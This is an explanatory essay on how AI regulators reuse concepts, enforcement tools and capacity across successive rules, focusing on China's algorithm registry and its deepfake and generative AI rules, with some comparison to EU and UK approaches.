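# How regulators carry lessons from one AI rule to the next

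## Why rules trail the technology, and what a regulator can carry forward

Governments use statutes, agency rules and settlements to control how companies build and offer artificial intelligence. Much of this regulation suits the systems that were on the market when officials began drafting better than the ones on sale when it takes effect. For example, on 25 November 2022 the heads of three Chinese government bodies signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which regulates deepfakes, meaning images, video, sound or text that an algorithm has generated or altered. Five days later the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and Chinese officials were soon drafting new rules.

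Chinese regulators reused part of an earlier rule in the new draft, which directed companies to a registry of algorithms that the earlier rule had set up, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Regulators in Brussels, in American state capitals and in the agencies that oversee medical software and privacy also face the question of how much of a rule they can use again if it is going to be late anyway.

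### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between technical and legal change the pacing problem. The AI policy paper *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as the "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change" and credits the idea to legal scholarship from 2007 and 2011. That work found two causes, which need different solutions.

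One reason rules trail the technology is that some laws assume conditions won't change. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the US Congress imposed increasingly heavy duties on states with too much ozone in their air, and it tied every level of duty to the ozone standard of the day, which was 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the form of the standard, the levels no longer made sense, and litigation followed. AI law has a similar problem. Some governments set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and use them to decide which safeguards its developer must adopt. But developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power while it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)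 warns that this may weaken such thresholds.

Rules also trail the technology because legal procedure is slow. When an American appeals court reviewed the antitrust case against Microsoft in 2001, the conduct at issue was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Congress took until 1996 to update the Delaney Clause, a 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals. Scientists had soon come to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but when regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, the courts refused to let them. The best AI systems, by contrast, improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

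Politics lengthens the delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the gains from an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A company therefore knows early what a rule would cost it, but the people it would protect may not yet know they need one.

Delay is sometimes justified, though. People need law to be stable enough to plan around, and a rule made before anyone knows how a technology will develop can lock in a bad version of it.

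### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) centres on the problem of when to control a technology. Genus and Stirling quote the key passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge wrote that a technology can still be controlled in its early stages, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify controlling it; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

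In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these harms but could do little about them cheaply. Croy explains that technologies become harder to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

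Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better, and advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of the argument, including the advice to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on one.

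Croy argues that a government cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for without some ability to predict. This applies even to a narrow rule that a regulator can replace next year, though such a rule looks like the sort of decision Collingridge wanted. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, because someone has to monitor for errors and put up with them until the correction arrives, and nobody can estimate those costs in the early days of a technology. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either.

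Croy's answer to this problem is that people are seldom completely ignorant. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology in some sense, yet its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Genus and Stirling find a similar point in Collingridge, that knowledge from similar decisions may prevent big mistakes even when knowledge of the technology at hand is missing. This is the best theoretical reason to care what regulators carry from one rule to the next. Although an agency that has regulated news feeds and deepfakes does not know what chatbots will do, it knows something about which disclosures companies can produce and which of its own demands turned out to be useless.

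### Narrow rules, broad laws and repeated ones

A vertical rule targets one application or form of a technology, such as the algorithms that choose what appears in a news feed. A comprehensive statute, often called a horizontal law, tries to cover most uses of the technology at once. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI applications into four levels of risk, from banned uses to those left to voluntary measures, and attaches a fixed set of duties to each level.

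Iterative regulation describes the timing of rules, while the other two terms describe their scope. A government regulates iteratively when it issues a new rule to fill the gaps in a flawed or incomplete one, without waiting until it can write a complete law. Iterative regulation doesn't have to be narrow, since a parliament could amend a comprehensive statute every year, and a vertical rule can go unchanged for decades. In practice, though, iterative rules tend to be narrow because a short rule on one application is easier to revise. Chinese officials describe this combination with the slogan *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible", and Sheehan (2026) contrasts it with the European approach in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

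Real laws mix vertical and comprehensive approaches, so the two terms are best read as the direction in which a law leans. The AI Act states broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, national regulators and courts. It also has annexes that the EU can update, and it lets officials fill in parts of the law through delegated acts, which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) singles out as a way to refine a statute over time. China's vertical rules, meanwhile, cover wide ranges of applications. The one on recommendation algorithms covers both social media feeds and the software that sets expected waiting times for food deliveries. These rules also share regulatory tools, most importantly the registry. The Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023) concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient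 on its own.

### Concepts, tools and capacity

Regulators can carry over three sorts of thing, and they travel very differently.

Concepts are the words of the law: its definitions, the triggers that decide who must comply, and the duties that follow. China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms required a filing for algorithms with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", roughly the power to sway opinion or get people to act together. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* records that the deepfake rules used the same trigger and referred back to the same filing procedure. Reusing a phrase takes a drafter almost no effort, but the phrase can fit badly in the new rule, and nobody will notice until a company has to apply it.

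Enforcement tools are procedures and powers, such as the filing procedure, which requires companies to report how they trained an algorithm, on what data and with what security risks. The filings give the regulator a database. Sheehan compares this registry to scaffolding that makes each later rule easier to build, but adds that the information in it may or may not prove useful to anyone. An agency can reuse a tool for years because it already has it, whether or not the tool is useful.

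Capacity is the staff, expertise, testing bodies and working relationships that an agency needs to apply any of this. When officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, first met companies to discuss their filings, they reportedly showed so little understanding of the technology that company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain it. Four years later, Sheehan judged that the officials understood it much better and that enforcement had become "far more streamlined and reasonable". This is one close observer's judgement, unsupported by measurement, but it is plausible because the officials had spent those years designing tests with companies and reviewing the results.

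Capacity is also the hardest to move. A ministry can quickly copy another ministry's definition, but experience belongs to individual staff, who change jobs. The Carnegie Endowment warned that agencies that fail to coordinate will start from scratch each time a new department faces an AI problem, and that agencies without money and technical staff will be no match for the businesses they oversee.

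### When a change counts as learning

A second rule that resembles the first is weak evidence of learning. The political scientist Peter Hall gave the standard definition of learning by governments in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. By his definition, a government learns when it deliberately adjusts what a policy aims at, or the means it uses, because of earlier experience or new information. These adjustments vary in depth. A government that wants to relieve poverty among the old can change the level of the pension, replace the pension with another instrument, or decide that poverty among the old is no longer its main concern. In AI law, raising a computing threshold would be the shallowest kind of change, and adding a registry would be a change of instrument.

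Hall did not assume that learning improves anything. Governments, like children, can learn bad habits. A stricter test is more useful for judging whether regulators carried forward something of value: the later rule keeps what worked, it drops what failed, and someone can trace the change to experience with the earlier rule. The last condition matters most and is the hardest to meet. It requires a documented problem under the old rule, such as a duty that companies could not fulfil or a filing that officials never used, and a later change that addresses that problem. An official explanation helps, although officials have reasons to describe any change as a lesson.

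Copying can look like learning from the outside. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) separate learning, in which a government responds to how a policy turned out elsewhere, from emulation, in which it adopts a policy because its peers value it or because the policy lends legitimacy. Data can show the difference when there are many cases. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed three kinds of antismoking policy through the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They found separate evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities, competed economically with their neighbours and gave way to pressure from state governments. Imitation faded faster than the other effects. Nobody can run that analysis on AI rules yet, because only a handful of governments have them, with a few rules each. Researchers have to trace the influences case by case,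 through drafts and revisions.

Political reversal can also look like learning. Under President Trump and then President Biden, US agencies took opposite positions on what lenders must explain when an algorithm decides on credit. The Carnegie Endowment used this example to show how fragile rules can be when they rest on an agency's interpretation. A new administration may have good reasons to drop a rule, but if it would have dropped the rule whatever the results, the change did not come from experience. In practice, political reversal and learning can be hard to separate. Hall insisted that the struggle for power and the effort to work out what to do are often intertwined. Britain's turn from Keynesian to monetarist economics, for example, involved both accumulated policy failures and an election.

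### Five measures for comparing rules

Five measures cover most of what matters in a comparison: delay, coverage, cost of compliance, enforceability and durability.

Delay is the time between the appearance of a technology or a harm and the day a binding duty applies to it. Its length depends heavily on the starting point chosen. The Chinese Communist Party identified deepfakes as a threat sometime between 2017 and 2019, so the delay for China's deepfake rules was at least three years if measured from then. It was only 41 days if measured from the release of ChatGPT, because officials had signed the rules before the chatbot came out.

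Coverage is the range of systems and harms that a rule's duties address. A rule's formal scope tends to be broader than its coverage, because the rule can apply to a new product while its duties address an older concern.

Compliance burdens companies with waiting and confusion as well as paperwork and testing. Sheehan found that repeated rulemaking can confuse companies and that Chinese regulators accept this as a consequence of governing a fast-changing field. After the 2023 rules on generative AI, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on such products and turned to industrial uses of AI. Regulators can easily miss the companies that gave up, since those companies file nothing. The health of the industry as a whole is a poor measure of these burdens because, in Sheehan's account, capital, research talent and computing power mattered far more than regulation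 to how Chinese AI companies fared.

A rule is enforceable if an agency can detect a breach and make the company change what it does. Enforcement fails when companies practise "symbolic compliance", which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describes as adopting the committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without changing the underlying practice. The Carnegie Endowment noted that some Chinese requirements are so vague that officials can use them to force almost any change they like. Such rules are easy to enforce, but companies cannot know in advance what would satisfy them.

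Durability is how long a rule stays useful and in force as technology and governments change. How durable iterative regulation appears depends heavily on whether one counts the rules or the tools they leave behind, since a rule that lasts eight months may leave a registry that lasts ten years. The iterative approach would fail by definition if one counted only rules, but counting only tools would overstate its success, because old procedures also survive through habit.

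Delay is the easiest of these to observe, because laws carry dates, so commentators tend to cite it. On its own, it is weak evidence of how good a law is. A government can move quickly by leaving difficult terms undefined or skipping the argument over who should bear the costs, which later leads to confusion or weak enforcement. A slower government may have settled some of those disputes, or it may simply have taken longer. China's deepfake rules took effect on 10 January 2023, and that April the CAC published a draft that covered almost exactly the same ground.

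## China's algorithm registry, from news feeds to chatbots

The CAC created its algorithm registry under its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which grew out of the Communist Party's anger at a news app. It later reused the registry for deepfakes and chatbots, and generative AI now accounts for most of the entries.

### The campaign against Toutiao

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao in 2012. An algorithm chose stories to match each reader's interests, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, the founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company should not try to teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms.

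In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces the recommendation rules to this quarrel. In September 2017, the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days for spreading vulgar content, closing readers off from other views and harming creators' copyright. That December, the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its feed of social news with a channel for the party's account of events. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app for sharing jokes.

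Some of the complaints were fair, since deceptive medical advertisements and borderline pornography were real problems on Chinese platforms. But Sheehan argues that the party cared most about who decides what people read. It had always been able to hold some person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had no such person.

ByteDance's punishment did not make clear what other companies had to do. In early 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a committee on AI and online content, led by a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry. The committee drafted a pledge for companies and a list of technical requirements for recommendation systems, and by 2020 the alliance was offering news apps a certificate based on them.

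The CAC's first binding rules on the subject, in December 2019, were a small part of a broader regulation on online content. They required platforms to respect users' "right to make selections" but did not define it. The 2021 rules specify that users can switch recommendations off and choose or delete the tags a service uses to personalise them. This comes close to passing the stricter test of learning because the later text fixes a specific defect in the earlier one, although the link is an inference from comparing the two.

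In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a long list of matters that needed legislation. The CAC published draft rules on 27 August 2021 and signed the final version with three other agencies on 31 December. The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and do not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

### Delivery workers and prices

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of an industry with about 6 million riders. Their algorithms had cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, and it caused an outcry. Ele.me gave customers the option of waiting five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021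 seven agencies told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate algorithm", and a month later the CAC added a clause on workers to its draft. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the clause.

Labour conditions are an unusual subject for an internet regulator. Sheehan attributes the CAC's interest to its work monitoring and censoring online discussion, which makes it quick to notice public anger. The authorities were much less receptive to the riders themselves, and police often detained their strike leaders.

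Another clause forbids companies from using customers' habits and preferences to charge them unreasonably different prices. Sheehan connects this clause to the government's 2021 crackdown on large technology platforms.

Both clauses were already in the draft, as shown in *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford-based project that translates Chinese technology policy. The final text, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), spells out the riders' rights to pay and rest and adds clauses on monopolies, fake news and the needs of elderly users. The monopoly clause probably came from the market regulator, which had joined as a signatory. Officials removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" and raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $16,000 at the time.

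Companies can receive that fine if they fail to file their algorithm and refuse to correct the failure. The rules set no fine for violating the clauses on workers and prices, and refer officials to other laws instead. Delivery companies still responded to the rules. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not try to measure whether riders were better off, but anecdotal evidence suggests that their work remained gruelling and precarious.

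### Who has to file

The 2021 rules cover algorithms that personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, dispatch work, or generate and synthesise content. The draft included generative algorithms fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, which probably made it easier to add chatbots to the registry later.

Providers have to file only if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", and the 2021 rules define neither phrase. The CAC had been using them for years. In October 2017, a month after the articles against Toutiao, it issued rules for online news services, published in English as DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). A news service had to assess its own security before it introduced a function with "a news or public opinion nature or social mobilization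 capabilities", and then ask the authorities to do their own assessment.

The CAC's November 2018 rules dropped the reference to news and applied the phrase to internet services in general. They also defined it, which the 2021 rules do not. The definition, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, mini-apps and similar services. It then adds any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could incite people to engage in specific activities. A company also had to repeat its assessment if a new technology greatly changed the service's power to do these things. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, interpreted this as a sign that the government wanted to prepare for shocks from new technology and neutralise them.

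This definition is so broad that it leaves out very little. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang and Yang of the law firm Guantao advise companies that any service offering information to the public may fall under it. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report that in practice the duty covers all AI services open to the public in China, including those developed abroad.

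The CAC thus carried one phrase, almost unchanged, from news sites to social media, then to recommendation feeds and finally to chatbots. This confused companies. The phrase describes a microblog well, but it is less clear how an app that recommends parenting tips has the power to mobilise society, and the first batch of filings included one. According to Sheehan, many companies did not know at first which of their applications the rules covered.

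### What a company submits, and what the public sees

A company files online, in two stages. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide from Guangzhou's city government, the company first files information about itself and can file an algorithm only after officials have approved that information. In the first stage, it must submit a business licence, a signed letter of commitment and its legal representative's identity papers. It must also name a person responsible for the algorithm and prove that this person works there. This requirement looks deliberate, given how the party's quarrel with Toutiao began.

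In the second stage, the company describes the algorithm's type and purpose, data sources, model architecture, logic and measures against risk. It then links the algorithm to a product. According to Pi and colleagues, this includes giving details of each path by which users reach the algorithm, the number of monthly users, the controls over personalisation and the protections for minors.

When the registry opened, much of what companies had to file was unknown. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, pieced together part of it from screenshots in the CAC's user manual. They found that a company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the algorithm and disclose whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. They also concluded that the government apparently does not get the code, although some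 observers had assumed it would.

The company must also upload a security self-assessment, which covers the algorithm's risks and the company's safeguards. Sheehan thought the CAC had likely modelled this on the assessment in its 2018 rules. Those rules had companies examine areas including their moderation staff, checks on users' real identities, records of users' posts, and arrangements for helping the police and security agencies.

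Pi and colleagues later examined the CAC's seven templates for the report, which cover different types of algorithm. All of them require measures to reduce risk and protect users' rights, and the other requirements vary by type. A company that recommends content has to explain how it keeps that content diverse. One that dispatches workers has to explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions, and one that offers generative AI has to cover the security of its model and data. This division is sensible because questions about content diversity don't apply to a delivery platform.

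Little of this becomes public. The CAC publishes each algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the names of the company and product, and a filing number. Companies also write a plain-language description for the public. The first thirty filings, published in August 2022, included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. The social media company Weibo explained that it calculates its list of popular searches by adding up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplying the total by a coefficient for interaction. Sheehan and Du remarked that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this.

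A company has only 10 working days after starting a service to file. If the papers are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a number, which the company must display prominently on its website or app. The company must report any change to the filed information within 10 working days; the draft had allowed five. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing. Each extra detail required on the form is therefore another that the company may have to update.

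### Older filing practice

The Chinese name for the system, *beian*, means putting something on record. Chinese authorities have long kept such records of things like construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. They moved the practice online well before they began registering algorithms. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005) required operators of non-commercial websites to file through an online system before they could run a site.

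The CAC set up its own registry in 2019 for services based on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The rules, translated by DigiChina, combine registration with content controls and penalties, much as the algorithm rules do. The CAC is still adding to the registry. Digital Policy Alert records that it published a 23rd batch of names, covering 33 services, on 12 May 2026. Such a registry can evidently last for years, though that doesn't show that anyone consults it.

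The algorithm registry departed from this tradition by publishing descriptions of how the registered algorithms work. Sheehan found two possible sources for the idea. One is the legal scholar Liu Deliang, who called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. The other is New York City, which had begun to publish a directory of the algorithms its agencies used. An expert whom the CAC consulted on the recommendation rules brought up the directory. New York's directory gives citizens information about their government's algorithms, but the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives citizens.

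Filing had traditionally differed from licensing in that the authorities recorded what was filed without judging it. The 2021 rules, as written, keep this distinction, since a company files after launch and officials must accept any complete filing.

### A second track for large models

The registry changed when generative AI arrived. The deepfake rules extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to others, and the CAC added a separate filing process for them. The chatbot rules of July 2023 did not change the procedure and only required providers to meet their existing filing duties. Sheehan reports that officials then began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. This made registration something like a licence, although the written rules had not changed.

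That informal back-and-forth developed into a second track. Pi and colleagues describe the older track as concerned with what a service does to its users and the newer one as concerned with the model itself, including its training data and how well its developer can control it. A company filing a large model submits a longer self-assessment and several documents that an ordinary algorithm filing does not need:

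- the service agreement for the model
- the rules that its staff followed in labelling training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model's answers

The company also deals with officials in person, following steps set out in Guangzhou's guide. It gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, does its own evaluation, and submits the documents with test accounts. Only some of these accounts have the company's additional content controls switched on, so a tester can compare the bare model with the product the public will use. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises it or the documents according to the office's comments and resubmits. If it passes, the office sends the application to the national CAC, which repeats the review and testing, then either issues a number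 or makes the company start over. The guide gives no time limit for any of these steps.

If a company's service calls someone else's filed model through an interface, the company can register the service without submitting a security assessment report.

Pi and colleagues describe the whole system as approval before market entry. That is right for large models, but according to their own comparison, officials on the older track make only a procedural check through the online system. The difference is less clear in practice because some app stores now require a filing number before they list an app.

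The second track also has weaker legal support. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for its most demanding part, the offline consultations and testing. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that disputes over the legal nature of algorithm filing have made even the older track harder to apply. Reusing an existing tool let the CAC move quickly because it did not need to create a licensing system in law, but a company that cannot get its chatbot accepted has few written rules to invoke.

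### What 5,822 entries can tell

Pi and colleagues provide the fullest count of the registry, in a study comparing it with a British register of algorithms. They collected the laws, guidance, templates and other official documents on both, and compared the two systems' aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements, and arrangements for publishing and updating entries. They also analysed the public entries. This is slow work for the Chinese registry, because the CAC releases entries in batches of Word files and offers no way to search them.

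The CAC created China's algorithm registry for news feeds, but most of its entries are now generative AI products. By November 2025 it held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations. Services that offer generative AI directly to users made up 67.3% of them, and generative AI that one company supplies to another made up a further 20%. Few recommendation algorithms appeared in 2022, and generative AI has accounted for almost all of the growth since mid-2023.

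Seventy-six per cent of the organisations had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek, whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two. The first had appeared in June 2024, seven months earlier, so an attentive reader of the registry can occasionally notice a company before it becomes widely known.

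However, filings are an imperfect measure of activity because several local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file. Some of the growth may reflect these subsidies, but nobody has worked out how much.

The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, differs from China's in nearly every respect. It covers only the public sector's own tools. It began as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. It had fewer than ten entries in 2022 and about eighty by 2025. Each department fills in the same template, with a short summary and a much longer account of the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. Anyone can search the entries online, but nobody in government reviews them or penalises a department that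 leaves a tool out.

Pi and colleagues show how a registry entry can be left incomplete and out of date. In 2022, two English police forces registered a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors, far more than any public filing in China would include. In it, the forces also promised an impact assessment before they started using the tool. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and only other sources revealed that they had put the project on hold.

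British readers therefore get detailed entries that no official has checked. Chinese officials may have checked the entries in their registry, but the public learns almost nothing from them. Pi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not measure whether either register is effective. They studied how the registers are designed, mostly from public documents, and could not observe how Chinese officials verify a filing. Their count is good evidence of the registry's coverage, but it cannot show that any algorithm became safer or that officials ever acted on information in a filing.

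### What officials can check

The officials who needed metaphors to follow ByteDance's account of its algorithms had outside help writing the rules, because the CAC knew a great deal about controlling online content but much less about machine learning. According to Sheehan, it may consult more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of the text. This helps an agency write a better rule than its own staff could, but the staff may then have to apply a rule that outsiders understand better than they do.

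Some of the borrowed knowledge has lasted. Shi Lin, a director at the think tank that led the 2019 committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, headed that committee and in 2023 took charge of the same alliance's new committee on AI safety and security. The seven self-assessment templates are another good sign. Pi and colleagues think they show a sophisticated understanding of how algorithms differ and what harm each can do, but the people who read the answers may not be the ones who designed the templates. There is little direct evidence of how well officials understand the technology. Sheehan wrote in early 2024 that officials had evolved since the first meetings with companies, but gave examples only of changes in the registry and its use, which are weak evidence of their understanding.

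Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Sheehan and Du noted in 2022 that even the developers of a deep learning system cannot easily explain its decisions, so a regulator may not be able to predict the system's behavior from even a completely honest filing. Officials reviewing a recommendation algorithm depend largely on the company's description of it. The second track has an advantage here, because officials with a test account for a chatbot can ask it questions and read the answers. This takes far less technical knowledge, and the company cannot do it for them.

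The older track remains in force alongside the new one, and it requires a lot of paperwork. The CAC registers each algorithm separately, so a company needs one filing for the algorithm that recommends videos and another for the one that filters them, even if both run in the same app. Sheehan reports that some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. This paperwork might be worthwhile if officials could combine the filings to learn how the whole app treats its users. If they can only confirm that each form is complete, they learn very little from a fifth filing, and the company still has to prepare it.

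## China's deepfake rules and the chatbot rules that followed within months

The deepfake rules, the second set to use the CAC's registry, already mentioned software that answers questions, so it isn't obvious why the CAC wanted another set for chatbots within months.

### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an anonymous user posted a clip from a 1994 Chinese television drama with one actress's face swapped for another's. It went viral, and within two days the user took it down and apologised. Sheehan traces the deepfake rules to this clip. In April, legislators revising China's civil code proposed a ban on using "information technology fabrication" to violate people's rights over their own likeness. They said "some ministries" had asked them to deal with face-swapping.

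That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and critics raised fears about privacy and misinformation. Two months later, the CAC and two other bodies issued rules on online audio and video. They banned the use of deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks these rules were probably a slapdash response to Zao, since they did not make clear which applications they covered or what a label had to look like. Later rules repeated the idea of labelling.

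Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had reason to worry about new rules because its streaming services, film studio and online games could all use AI-generated material. In a May 2020 report, its research institute argued that calling all such material "deepfakes" was "amateur and unscientific" and gave the technology a bad name. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but warned governments not to regulate in a hurry.

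Chinese state media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for legislation that December, but the CAC's draft rules of January 2022 used the new term throughout. Nobody outside the process knows how it got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or the drafters may have picked it up from policy discussions.

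Tencent's new name for the technology may have led to broader regulation. Officials had been worried mainly about face swaps, but the report described many other uses to show how valuable the technology could be. The rules adopted a similarly broad definition that includes generated text and image enhancement. Sheehan leaves open whether the report caused this or whether officials had planned a broad rule anyway. If the report did lead to the broad definition, Tencent's search for a gentler word helped bring chatbots under Chinese law before ChatGPT existed.

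### What the deepfake rules require

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the final text in English as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The provisions define deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and list "question-and-answer dialogues" among the examples. Most duties fall on the companies that offer such services to users, but some fall on "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology.

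The deepfake rules require two kinds of label and forbid anyone to remove or hide either. Providers must attach a mark to everything their users generate or edit, in a way that doesn't interfere with its use. They must also add a conspicuous label if the material could confuse or mislead the public. The list of services that need this second label includes face swaps, imitated voices and realistic virtual scenes, but the first item is software that imitates a person in conversation or writing.

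Providers must check users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish anything. They must also review what users enter and what the software produces. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must remind users to notify the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, but doesn't have to obtain the consent itself. Providers whose services can sway public opinion and their technical supporters must file with the algorithm registry, and app stores must check that they have done so.

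Sources give different dates for these rules because they record different events. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 28 January 2022, which Creemers (2022) translated into English in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions*. The CAC and two ministries signed the final text on 25 November, the date given in the CAC's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022). It was published on 11 December, as a copy from the law firm Sidley (2022) shows. ChatGPT came out between the signing and the publication, so companies first saw the final rules eleven days after its release and thirty days before the rules took effect.

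### Why the CAC wanted another rule

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 91 days after the deepfake rules took effect. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who was also on OpenAI's board at the time, found the timing curious. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions to the draft, she described the deepfake rules as a solid initial foundation for regulating generative AI, including chatbots.

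Sheehan explains that the deepfake rules covered the right technology but addressed the wrong concern. A label warns people that a video they might take for real is synthetic, but it does much less for chatbot users, who already know that a machine is answering and need to know whether the answer is right. The CAC's own concern was whether the answers were politically acceptable. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out in the DigiChina collection that Chinese censorship had relied heavily on searching for forbidden words. Such searches work poorly on a system that composes a new answer to every question, so the CAC had to make companies control their models during development.

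The deepfake rules gave it little power to do that. Their clause on training data required companies to keep the data secure and follow privacy law, but set no standard for what the data contained. The rules also applied only to online services, which left out generative AI that runs offline. This gap was probably the least urgent, since most of the chatbots that Chinese companies were racing to build were online services.

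These reasons come from Sheehan's analysis. When the Cyberspace Administration of China explained the final chatbot rules in July, it listed false information, privacy, data security and bias as problems that generative AI had created, but it did not identify any fault in the deepfake rules.

### The three texts compared

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the April draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final version is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Officials signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The deepfake rules remain in force alongside it.

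| Subject | Deepfake rules, November 2022 | Draft on generative AI, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of online services that generate or edit content, and their technology suppliers | Providers of generative AI to the public; unclear for research | Providers of generative AI to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Truth of output | No fake news; correct and report false information | Output must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
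| Training data | Keep it secure and follow privacy law | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to make it more so |
| Copyright in training data | No clause | Data may not contain infringing content | Companies may not infringe others' rights |
| Forbidden output | Review prompts and results; act on violations and report them | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
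| Labels | Marks on all content; conspicuous labels where it could mislead | As in the deepfake rules | As in the deepfake rules |
| Real names | Required | Required | No clause |
| Filing and security assessment | For services that can sway opinion; suppliers must also file | For every public service, before launch | For services that can sway opinion |
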